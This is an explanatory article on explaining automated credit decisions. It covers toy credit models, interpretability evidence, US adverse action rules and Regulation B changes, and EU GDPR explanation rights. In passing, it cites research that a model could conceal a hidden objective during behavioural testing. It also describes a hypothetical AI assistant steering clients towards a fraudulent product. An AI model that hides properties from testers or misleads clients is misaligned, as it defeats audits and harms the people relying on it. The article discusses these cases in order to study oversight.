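# Reasons and mechanisms in AI accountability: what regulators and auditors can demand from model developers

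## What is the difference between a reason for a decision and the mechanism behind it?

Lenders and employers increasingly use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan or a job interview. AI accountability is the body of law, auditing practice and technical research meant to hold organisations responsible for how such software affects people. Much of it depends on explanations. In the United States and Europe, for example, the law often requires a lender to explain a refusal. A reason here is a statement about why a decision went as it did, and the mechanism is the computation inside the software that produced the decision. The reason may not accurately describe the mechanism, and someone who has only the reason cannot tell whether it does.

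Two simple credit models show how this happens. Model A rejects an applicant when debt payments exceed 43% of income. Model B ignores debt and rejects an applicant when the past default rate in their postcode exceeds 8%. Nine hypothetical people apply.

| Applicant | Debt payments (% of income) | Past defaults in postcode (%) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 3 | approves | approves |
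| 2 | 31 | 5 | approves | approves |
| 3 | 38 | 6 | approves | approves |
| 4 | 42 | 7 | approves | approves |
| 5 | 45 | 9 | refuses | refuses |
| 6 | 48 | 11 | refuses | refuses |
| 7 | 52 | 10 | refuses | refuses |
| 8 | 60 | 14 | refuses | refuses |
| 9 | 30 | 10 | approves | refuses |

Suppose the lender runs one of these models and gives an investigator the first eight rows. The explanation "Refused for high debt" fits all four refusals, and no approval contradicts it. It is true if the lender runs Model A but false for all four refusals if the lender runs Model B. The investigator can't tell which model is in use from these rows, because debt and local defaults happen to rise together in them. The models disagree only on the ninth applicant, who has low debt and a bad postcode.

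*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states the problem in general form. Two models are behaviourally equivalent under a set of tests if P_A(D) = P_B(D) for every dataset D that the tests could yield, meaning that both models are equally likely to produce D. No rule that relies on observed behaviour can then tell the models apart within those tests, but they may still behave differently outside them. The eight rows are such a set of tests, and the ninth applicant falls outside it.

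Model B's input also matters legally because a postcode can be a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected trait such as race. Górski (2026) warns in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that seemingly neutral data can bring race or gender into a credit score in this way without anyone noticing the correlation.

### Three kinds of explanation and the evidence each needs

A stated reason is what a decision-maker tells a person, a court or a regulator about why a decision went as it did. Producing one requires only knowing the decision and writing a sentence that fits it. *Follow the Norm* (2026) defends relying on such statements, arguing that accountability has always judged the explanation an actor offers to a forum, such as a court, and not internal processes that the forum cannot observe. The paper extends this argument to reasons that AI systems generate, since even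 a reason composed after the fact gives an auditor something to examine. That is a fair standard for holding a lender to the reasons it gives, but it does not establish whether those reasons are true of the model. An explanation is called faithful if it matches what the model computed, whether or not it sounds plausible.

A reason can also be true and still be a bad one. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how a result came about) and the context of justification (what grounds support it), and argues that the European right to an explanation should cover legal justification as well as a technical account. Model B shows why somebody has to check both. It refused applicants because of the default rate among their neighbours, which is much harder to defend than a respectable ground such as high debt, which was not why it refused anyone.

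A behavioural explanation describes how a model's outputs change with its inputs, using only pairs of inputs and outputs as evidence, without looking inside the model. "Refuses above 43% debt" correctly summarises both models' behaviour on the eight rows, but that result depends heavily on which rows were chosen. Someone who can submit invented applicants can find differences that the eight rows don't show. If they lower applicant 5's debt from 45% to 40% and leave the postcode unchanged, Model A approves the application and Model B still refuses it.

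If a model takes two inputs, each a whole percentage from 0 to 100, there are 10,201 possible applicants, and a tester could try them all. With twenty inputs of ten values each, there are 10^20, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about three million years. So a behavioural explanation of a realistic model always rests on a sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, includes this limit in its definition of behavioural study, which covers a model's outputs on a finite test set.

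A mechanistic explanation is an account of the internal computation that produced an output, tested by changing that computation. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for it. The analysis has to engage with the model's internals, and it has to support claims about cause and effect by intervening on them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires that the explanation be falsifiable, so that some experiment could show it to be wrong. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, offer a handy shorthand: explainability answers "why?" about an output, and interpretability answers "how?" about the workings. (Usage varies a good deal, and they say so.)

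In principle, no amount of behavioural testing can replace examining the mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two small networks, one whose four units feed back into each other and one in which signals run along a chain. At the moment of response, the same input gives the same output probabilities in both, but a measure of how far each network works as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the first and exactly zero for the second. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that moment cannot reveal this difference, however many are run. One step earlier, a unit in the interior behaves differently in the two networks.

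That result is less alarming for a refused applicant than it sounds. If two credit models agreed on every possible application, each applicant would get the same decision from either one, and the difference between the models would be mostly of scientific interest. Practical problems arise when models agree only on the inputs someone has tested. Barez and colleagues describe the usual case, in which one model relies on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on a shortcut that happened to work on the test data.

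### What is inside a model

A scoring model is a program that takes facts about an applicant and returns a number, which the lender compares with a cut-off. The simplest kind multiplies each fact by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Logistic regression works in a similar way, and a person with some training can see from its formula how it treats income or age.

A neural network is harder to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes data passing through layers of simple processing nodes, or "neurons", with a weight setting the strength of each connection between nodes. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes on its examples, so the developer chooses the training procedure but not the resulting rule. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing one input, so they change from one applicant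 to the next while the weights stay the same. A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can summarise, translate or write. Such networks can have billions of weights.

Models A and B can both be written as the same two-neuron network. One neuron computes how far debt exceeds 43, or zero if it does not. The other does the same for postcode defaults above 8. The network weights the two activations, adds them and refuses if the total is above zero:

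score = w₁ × max(0, debt − 43) + w₂ × max(0, postcode defaults − 8)

In Model A, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0. In Model B, w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1. Applicant 5 produces activations of 2 and 1 in both networks, so Model A totals 2, Model B totals 1, and both refuse. Applicant 9 produces activations of 0 and 2, so Model A totals 0 and approves, while Model B totals 2 and refuses.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. Model B's refusal circuit consists of the postcode input, the postcode neuron and the connection from there to the score. The debt neuron is present and active, but it is not part of the circuit. In a network this small, anyone can see that by reading two weights. In a large network, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so there may be no "debt neuron".

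### Why changing a value is stronger evidence than observing it

Suppose the investigator can see Model B's activations but has not worked out what the weights do. Across the eight rows, the debt neuron is above zero for exactly the four people whom the model refuses. If the investigator sets that neuron to zero for applicant 5 and runs the network again, the model still refuses. If they set the postcode neuron to zero instead, the model approves. The investigator would need to intervene to discover that debt does not cause the refusals, because the debt neuron predicts them perfectly.

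Real language models can also contain information at a place where changing it makes no difference. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied how models pick up a task from a few examples in their instructions. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads information out of activations, identified the task with 100% accuracy, but changing the activations at any single position in the text transferred the task 0% of the time.

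Intervening at nearly all the positions together, however, did transfer the task. The model was using the information, but it was spread so widely that no single position was necessary. An auditor who switches off one suspect component and sees no change has therefore not shown that the model ignores what the component represents.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Claims on the bottom rung, association, are about whether an activation goes along with refusal. Claims on the middle rung, intervention, are about whether changing the activation changes refusals. Claims on the top rung, the counterfactual, are about whether changing the activation would have changed the outcome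 for one particular input. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. A successful intervention shows that changing the activation alters refusals under the conditions tested, but not that this is the only mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of input. The same distinctions apply to credit decisions.

Counterfactual claims are easy to test in the two-neuron network, because anyone can rerun applicant 5 with one number changed. For large language models, Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is a problem because refused applicants usually want to know about a single case, their own.

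### Who asks for an explanation, and what for

The person affected wants to contest the decision, or at least to know what to do next. Górski lists understanding, contestability and recourse as things an explanation can provide, and notes that advice to cancel some credit cards might be useful, while advice to become younger is not. If the lender runs Model B and gives applicant 5 the unfaithful reason that debt was the problem, the applicant pays it down from 45% of income to 40%, applies again and is refused again. The applicant also doesn't challenge the postcode rule, because nobody has mentioned it. A faithful reason in ordinary words would have helped, but a printout of weights would not. Górski counts formulas that never connect to the person's situation among the failures of current practice.

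A regulator or court needs to check that the decision was lawful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives two grounds for legally requiring reasons: they let others oversee a decision, and they respect the autonomy of the person affected. In American administrative law, which governs public agencies, the legality of a decision depends on the reasons given for it. A private lender is not an agency, but its regulator has a similar task. It has to compare the reason with the law and then check whether the reason is true. With Model B, it also has to check whether postcode is serving as a proxy for race, which requires data on outcomes for different groups.

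Much of that work can be done without looking inside the model. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who work at the company Lexsi Labs, rate behavioural evidence as sufficient for putting bounds on bias, though they are otherwise critical of relying on behavioural tests. They rate it as insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. The division seems sound for lending too. An auditor can measure refusal rates by group from the model's outputs, but a finite set of tests can only refute the claim that the model never relies on postcode, not establish it.

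An auditor needs to predict how a system will behave in cases that nobody has tested. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this. Methods for computing reasons can highlight the label as the influential part of the image, but that did not explain why the model preferred the label to the fruit. Researchers then looked inside the model and found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which let them predict what written labels would do in other images. In the same way, an auditor who knows Model B's rule can predict its decision on applicant 9.

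### Who can see what

A person's access to a model limits which of these explanations they can check. Black-box access lets them only submit inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them read and alter the model's internals, including its weights and activations. An investigator who has only the eight-row file has less than black-box access because they cannot test new inputs, and a refused applicant has only one row of that file. Access to documents also matters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs black-box access with minimal information about the model and white-box access with comprehensive information, with a grey-box level between them.

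Access also depends on which company a person is dealing with. The developer builds the model, and the deployer, such as a lender or employer, uses it to make decisions about people. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both, but one company's product often runs on another company's model.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which a financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, and the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has grey-box access, which means it can compare logs with instructions and replay the parts of the system it controls, but cannot inspect the model. The developer can inspect the model, and so can test whether someone tampered with the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause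 from them, so its conclusion is less certain. Outside reviewers of the most advanced AI systems are often in a similar position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products.

In lending, the deployer writes to the applicant. A lender that rents its model can query it as often as the contract allows, and so might come across a case like applicant 9. The lender cannot inspect the model's internals to see which rule it applies, but it must still give the applicant a reason.

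## What must a US lender tell someone it refuses?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives refused applicants the right to a reason. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds, and required lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

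A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice, which either gives the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes someone's account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score.

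### Which factors counted, and how

Under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under the next comment, the lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without saying that the stay was too short. It must also name a factor even if the connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

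The law requires a lender to list the actual factors behind a refusal, but not to explain the mechanism. Model B refuses anyone whose postcode has a past default rate above 8%. This works like what the commentary calls an automatic denial, where the lender must disclose the specific factor responsible. The lender should therefore tell applicant 5 that the reason was the default rate in their postcode. Giving "high debt" as the reason would break the rule. The lender need not mention the 8% cut-off or explain why the neighbours' defaults should count.

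An input to a model is a reason for a refusal only if it affects the decision. Model B's two-neuron network takes in the applicant's debt but gives it a weight of zero. A lender that wrote its notices from a list of the model's inputs could wrongly give debt as a reason.

Loan officers and software often share these decisions, and the commentary covers that too. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If the applicant passes but an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the software scored the same facts. If the score falls in a grey band, where it neither approves nor refuses the application, and an officer then refuses it, the notice must give reasons from both stages.

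If a lender used a credit score in the decision, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the applicant the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if the number of credit inquiries is one of them). The CFPB states in the commentary that disclosing these factors does not satisfy the separate duty to explain the refusal.

### A scorecard worked through

The rule is easiest to apply to a points-based scorecard, which gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 200 points and refuses one who scores 160. The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen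 average.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 58 | 8 | 74 | 24 |
| Debt relative to income | 25 | 45 | 20 | 47 | 22 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 26 | 16 | 28 | 18 |
| Time in current job | 34 | 38 | 4 | 36 | 2 |
| Savings | 41 | 36 | −5 | 38 | −3 |
| Total | 160 | 203 | 43 | 223 | 63 |

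The applicant scored furthest below people who just passed on debt (45 − 25 = 20 points) and length of residence (26 − 10 = 16 points). Compared with all applicants, the largest gaps were in payment history (24 points) and debt (22 points). A lender that gives two reasons could therefore send either of two notices about the same refusal, and the commentary accepts both methods. It forbids leaving out a principal reason, but which factors are principal depends on the comparison. If the lender gave three reasons, the two notices would list the same factors in a different order. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, though the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

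Both notices describe the scorecard truthfully, but neither is a reliable guide to getting approved. If the applicant raised their points for debt and residence to the level of people who barely passed, they would gain 36 points, reach 196 and still be refused. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, would have to account for the 40-point gap. The notice need not mention the gap or how many points any factor was worth.

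This method works because a scorecard treats each factor separately. The applicant gets 25 points for debt whatever their job history. In a neural network, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others, so there may be no points to compare. The commentary allows any method that gives substantially similar results to the two it describes, but it does not explain how to check this when the model has no points. Lenders can instead use attribution methods such as Shapley values, which assign each input a number for how much it contributed to the output.

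### The CFPB's circulars on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender's duty to give reasons is the same whatever technology it uses. A lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the agency came close to requiring evidence that explanations computed after the fact are faithful to the model. It wrote that these explanations only approximate the model and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

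The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against giving vague reasons. The agency publishes a sample notice with a checklist of common reasons, but ticking the closest box is not enough if that reason is inaccurate. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable, even if the lender regarded profession as a sign of future earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, rather than just "purchasing history". The Federal Trade Commission had already alleged in 2008 that CompuCredit limited customers' credit lines because of behaviour that included shopping at pawn shops and night clubs.

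The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It wanted to issue only guidance that would reduce the burden on companies, and it was also cutting back its enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and left open the possibility of reissuing some documents, but it now marks its web page for the 2023 circular as archived.

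The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says in its entry on the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency did not question the conclusions of any document it withdrew. That seems right for these two circulars, which the notice lists without discussing. But the agency also said that its guidance had "in many instances" adopted readings that conflicted with the statutes.

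The withdrawal had a limited effect on refused applicants because the circulars were never binding on lenders. The regulation and its commentary require accuracy, and an appendix to the regulation contains the warning about ticking the closest box. The provisions that the circulars quote contain no exception for complicated models, so a court could reach the same conclusion as the 2022 circular without relying on it. Lenders no longer have the agency's explicit advice that they must validate explanations computed after the fact. They also face less risk of enforcement by the CFPB, although bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can also enforce the law and applicants can sue.

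### The end of the "effects test"

ECOA also forbids discrimination, and until 2026 Regulation B recognised two forms of it. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact, which the regulation called the "effects test", did not require intent. Under the old commentary, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed one group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal practice could reasonably meet that need as well.

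The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the effects test. The change took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it does not amend the duty to give reasons.

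The agency based its decision on the statute's wording. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, but those laws contain phrases about consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". The agency found no such phrase in ECOA.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received opposed the change. Some opponents pointed out that Congress wrote ECOA soon after the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment, and that the law contains a phrase the Court had used. They also cited a 1976 Senate report according to which courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB acknowledged the report but gave more weight to the statute's text.

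The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. According to the agency, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two more have assumed so without deciding. Judges ultimately decide what a statute means, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether they will accept the agency's reading.

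NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule severely weakens the CFPB's fair lending enforcement. The CFPB expects the rule to lower lenders' compliance costs and legal risk. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the CFPB lacked the data to quantify either effect.

### Does the mechanism matter more now?

The rule may seem to make the inside of a model more important, because refused applicants who can no longer win by showing unequal results will have to show what the model used. Suppose Model B refuses Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. Under the effects test, applicants could have used those figures to challenge the lender's practice and press it to justify its postcode rule, without knowing how the model computed its score.

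Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion now breaks the law only if it functions as a proxy for a protected trait and someone "designed or applied" it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of that trait. Whether a criterion functions as a proxy depends partly on the model's mechanism. If the criterion is postcode, for example, an investigator has to establish that the model relies on it, and then needs data about residents to find out how closely postcode tracks race.

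An investigator who sets Model B's postcode neuron to zero can show that it drives the refusals, but not why anyone put postcodes into the model. The investigator is more likely to find that reason in emails, design documents and records of rejected alternatives. Training can also produce a proxy that nobody chose, and an investigator who has to prove intent could then lose the case even with a complete and correct account of the mechanism.

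A lender might also discover such a proxy and keep using it. The text of the new comment does not make clear whether this would count as using the proxy with the forbidden intention. If courts decided that it did, inspecting a model could produce evidence against the lender, so lenders would have a reason not to inspect their models.

The agency also did not rule out using unequal results as evidence of disparate treatment. Industry commenters asked it to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove such a case. The CFPB declined, saying that courts are better placed to decide what evidence is enough. A large disparity may still help persuade a judge that a lender discriminated intentionally, particularly if the lender cannot give a convincing reason for the criterion that caused it.

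Disparate-impact claims are also still possible under laws other than ECOA. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, so a mortgage lender can still face one. Some state laws allow them too, and Colorado has also legislated specifically on automated decisions. One commenter on the rule expected banks to keep their existing checks because these claims remain possible. But a 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, so future cases seem more likely to come from states and private plaintiffs than from federal agencies.

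The case for looking at mechanism is therefore strongest for non-housing credit, such as credit cards and car loans, in states with no disparate-impact law. For those applicants, the adverse action notice may be the only evidence of what the model used. If it reads "default rate in your postcode", they have something specific to challenge. The duty to explain was partly meant to work this way. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB quoted court rulings that lenders will be discouraged from discriminating if they know they must explain their decisions.

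### What bank supervisors expect

Bank examiners can ask for much more than an applicant can. They have long expected banks to manage "model risk", the risk of harm when a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Federal bank regulators issued revised guidance on 17 April 2026, but it excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that reads loan applications and drafts recommendations. The bank would still have to give the applicant accurate reasons, because the notice duty applies to all credit decisions.

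The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, took a broader approach in November. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The term "super intelligence" here means AI of any kind, following a recent executive order.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, includes credit decisions among the uses the framework covers. The OCC's list of factors a bank might consider when classifying a system's risk includes explainability, the consequences of a decision, and whether the bank can reverse it. Examiners are to adjust their scrutiny to the stakes and to the bank's size and complexity. Under that approach, a simple model that refuses mortgages could deserve more scrutiny than an advanced chatbot that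 gives customers branch hours.

The OCC also accepts that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged and that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. But its framework is a weak way to hold banks to their stated reasons, because it mostly lists things a bank "may" document, assess or test, and the OCC says it does not intend to create new expectations or enforceable standards. An examiner who found that a bank had never validated the method behind its adverse action notices could use the framework to raise the issue, but would need Regulation B to establish a violation.

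The Federal Reserve also supervises banks. In July, *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported that its top regulator, Michelle Bowman, wanted banks to decide for themselves how best to use new technologies and thought AI could expand access to credit. In November another Fed governor, Michael Barr, was more cautious. He warned that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies, according to the trade press report *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026).

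Barr's warning is hard to reconcile with the new Regulation B. A lender might use rent records because they predict repayment, without knowing or caring that they also correlate with race. On the CFPB's reading, this would not violate ECOA, however unequal the results, because the lender did not intend them. The lender would still have to name rental history in its notice if that was a principal reason for a refusal. If the record came in a consumer report, as PYMNTS explains, the lender must also identify the company that supplied it, and the applicant can ask that company to correct any mistakes.

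## What can a refused applicant demand under European law?

A refused applicant in the European Union can sometimes demand an explanation from the company that calculated their credit score, even if a different company turned them down. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

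Academics argued for years over whether this gave people a right to an explanation of their own case. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. The EU's highest court settled the question in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

### The customer with two credit ratings

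The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025) concerns a customer whom the judgment calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract because an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the scoring company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her.

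The company lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not work out from this how her score had been produced. The company added nothing after the judgment, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had done enough. CK then took the council to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

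The Vienna court noticed that Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK a score indicating very good credit standing, yet she had been refused the contract based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The explanation she had received therefore seemed to describe a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. The court feared that the right to information would be useless if companies could supply false information and nobody could check it.

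The court appointed an expert, who said CK would need the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

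Other people's scores would help a refused applicant check a company's account of its scoring. Suppose the company says it scores applicants on three factors, weighted equally. An applicant who has 60 on all three gets a total of 60 whatever the weights are, so they cannot test the claim from their own case. Someone with 90, 60 and 30 would also get 60 under equal weights, but 75 if the real weights were 60%, 30% and 10%. With enough cases like the second one, and the data behind them, the company would find it hard to hide a false formula.

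### What the Court said she was owed

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The company had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. It could not refuse on the grounds that the process was too complex. The CFPB had taken the same position on complexity in its 2022 circular, but the European ruling is binding, and no agency can withdraw it.

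Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached the result that the phone operator relied on. Explaining the equal-weighting score would not be enough, and CK could also ask about the difference between the two results. If the company had never given her the profile it sent to the operator, she could demand that too, under the ordinary right to see one's data.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR to express their point of view and contest an automated decision, which they can hardly do if they cannot understand the reasons for it.

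The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it can tell an applicant more than an American adverse action notice does. If Model B refused applicant 5, the lender would say that a postcode with a default rate of 8% or lower would have meant approval, whereas an American lender could leave out the cut-off.

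A true counterfactual can still leave out something important. A third model might refuse only people with both debt above 43% of income and a postcode default rate above 8%. It too would refuse applicant 5. The lender could truthfully say that debt of 43% or less would have meant approval, without mentioning the postcode. That alone should not satisfy the ruling, since the applicant must also be able to understand which data the lender used. But an applicant told only about debt has no obvious way of knowing that anything is missing.

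### Who gets to see the formula

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, so it would cover the expert's list of scores.

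Scholars disagree about how much applicants gained from the ruling. *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory*, an article from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, argues that the Court made it harder for people to assess a system independently by excluding in-depth technical disclosure and adding a burdensome balancing procedure. In *Explaining Explainability*, by contrast, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) argue that the right could in principle extend even to a model's learned parameters if these helped someone understand and contest the result.

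Under the judgment, handing over a formula does not fulfil the duty to explain, but national courts are not forbidden from ordering its disclosure as well. An applicant who wants the formula in order to check the explanation still has little in the judgment to rely on, and the "Pyrrhic" reading seems closer to what most people will experience. According to Górski, national courts had generally concluded before the ruling that companies need not reveal enough for someone to recalculate their score.

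The ruling is more useful against vague explanations. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only the weight of each factor across all cases, and Górski reports that an Austrian court took a similar view. These overall weights can mislead an applicant, because income might count for half of a model's scoring in general while credit history decided that applicant's refusal. The Court requires an explanation of how a company reached "a specific result", which can hardly consist of overall weights alone.

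SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, answered a request with a standard list of the types of data it uses and pointed to explanations on its website. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse accepted this answer in June 2020. After the 2025 ruling, a court in Wiesbaden rejected the commissioner's interpretation, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

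### When a score counts as the decision

Dun & Bradstreet supplied CK's score, but the phone operator decided to refuse her a contract. Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a scoring company might argue that it isn't covered because it makes no decisions. If that argument succeeded, the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, since the lender might not know how the score was calculated.

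The Court had dealt with this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA used algorithms to calculate how likely people were to meet their payments but, as *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* notes, it did not itself grant or refuse credit. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The law firm Pinsent Masons attributes the result to the score's "determining role", since a negative rating would inevitably lead to a refusal. The Court also took into account that SCHUFA was best placed to explain the score.

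In Europe, unlike in the United States, the duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that has the formula. But this duty depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. If a loan officer treats the score as one factor among several, the scoring company can argue that it made no decision, and without an explanation the applicant may not find out how much the score counted.

### Three rights compared

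Two newer laws cover some of the cases that fall outside the GDPR. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk, and its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including credit assessment and employment. The revised Consumer Credit Directive sets rules for loans to consumers. Member states have had to apply it through national legislation since 20 November 2026.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
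|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with such effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
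| Who owes it | The controller, meaning the company responsible for the automated decision; this may be the scoring company | The deployer | The creditor |
| What must be explained | The logic involved, its significance and its expected consequences; since 2025, the procedure and principles actually applied | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision |
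| Applies from | May 2018 | August 2026 or December 2027, depending on how one reads the 2026 amendments | 20 November 2026 |

The directive is now the easiest law for a refused loan applicant to use. As Górski points out, automated processing only has to be "involved", so the lender cannot avoid the directive by having an employee approve the result. The applicant can also state their point of view and ask for a review of the decision.

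The directive also limits what lenders may consider. Article 18(3) requires them to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The default rate among someone's neighbours is arguably not information about that person's circumstances. If so, Model B's rule would be unlawful in Europe regardless of the lender's intent or whether postcode stands in for race.

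Article 86 may add little for borrowers. Its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the directive displaces it for credit scoring. Bauer and colleagues describe it as a residual safeguard for AI-influenced decisions that might otherwise escape scrutiny. If an employee had used CK's score as only one of several considerations, for example, the GDPR right might not have applied. The directive would not apply either, because an ordinary phone contract is generally not a credit agreement. Article 86 could still oblige the operator to explain what part the score had played.

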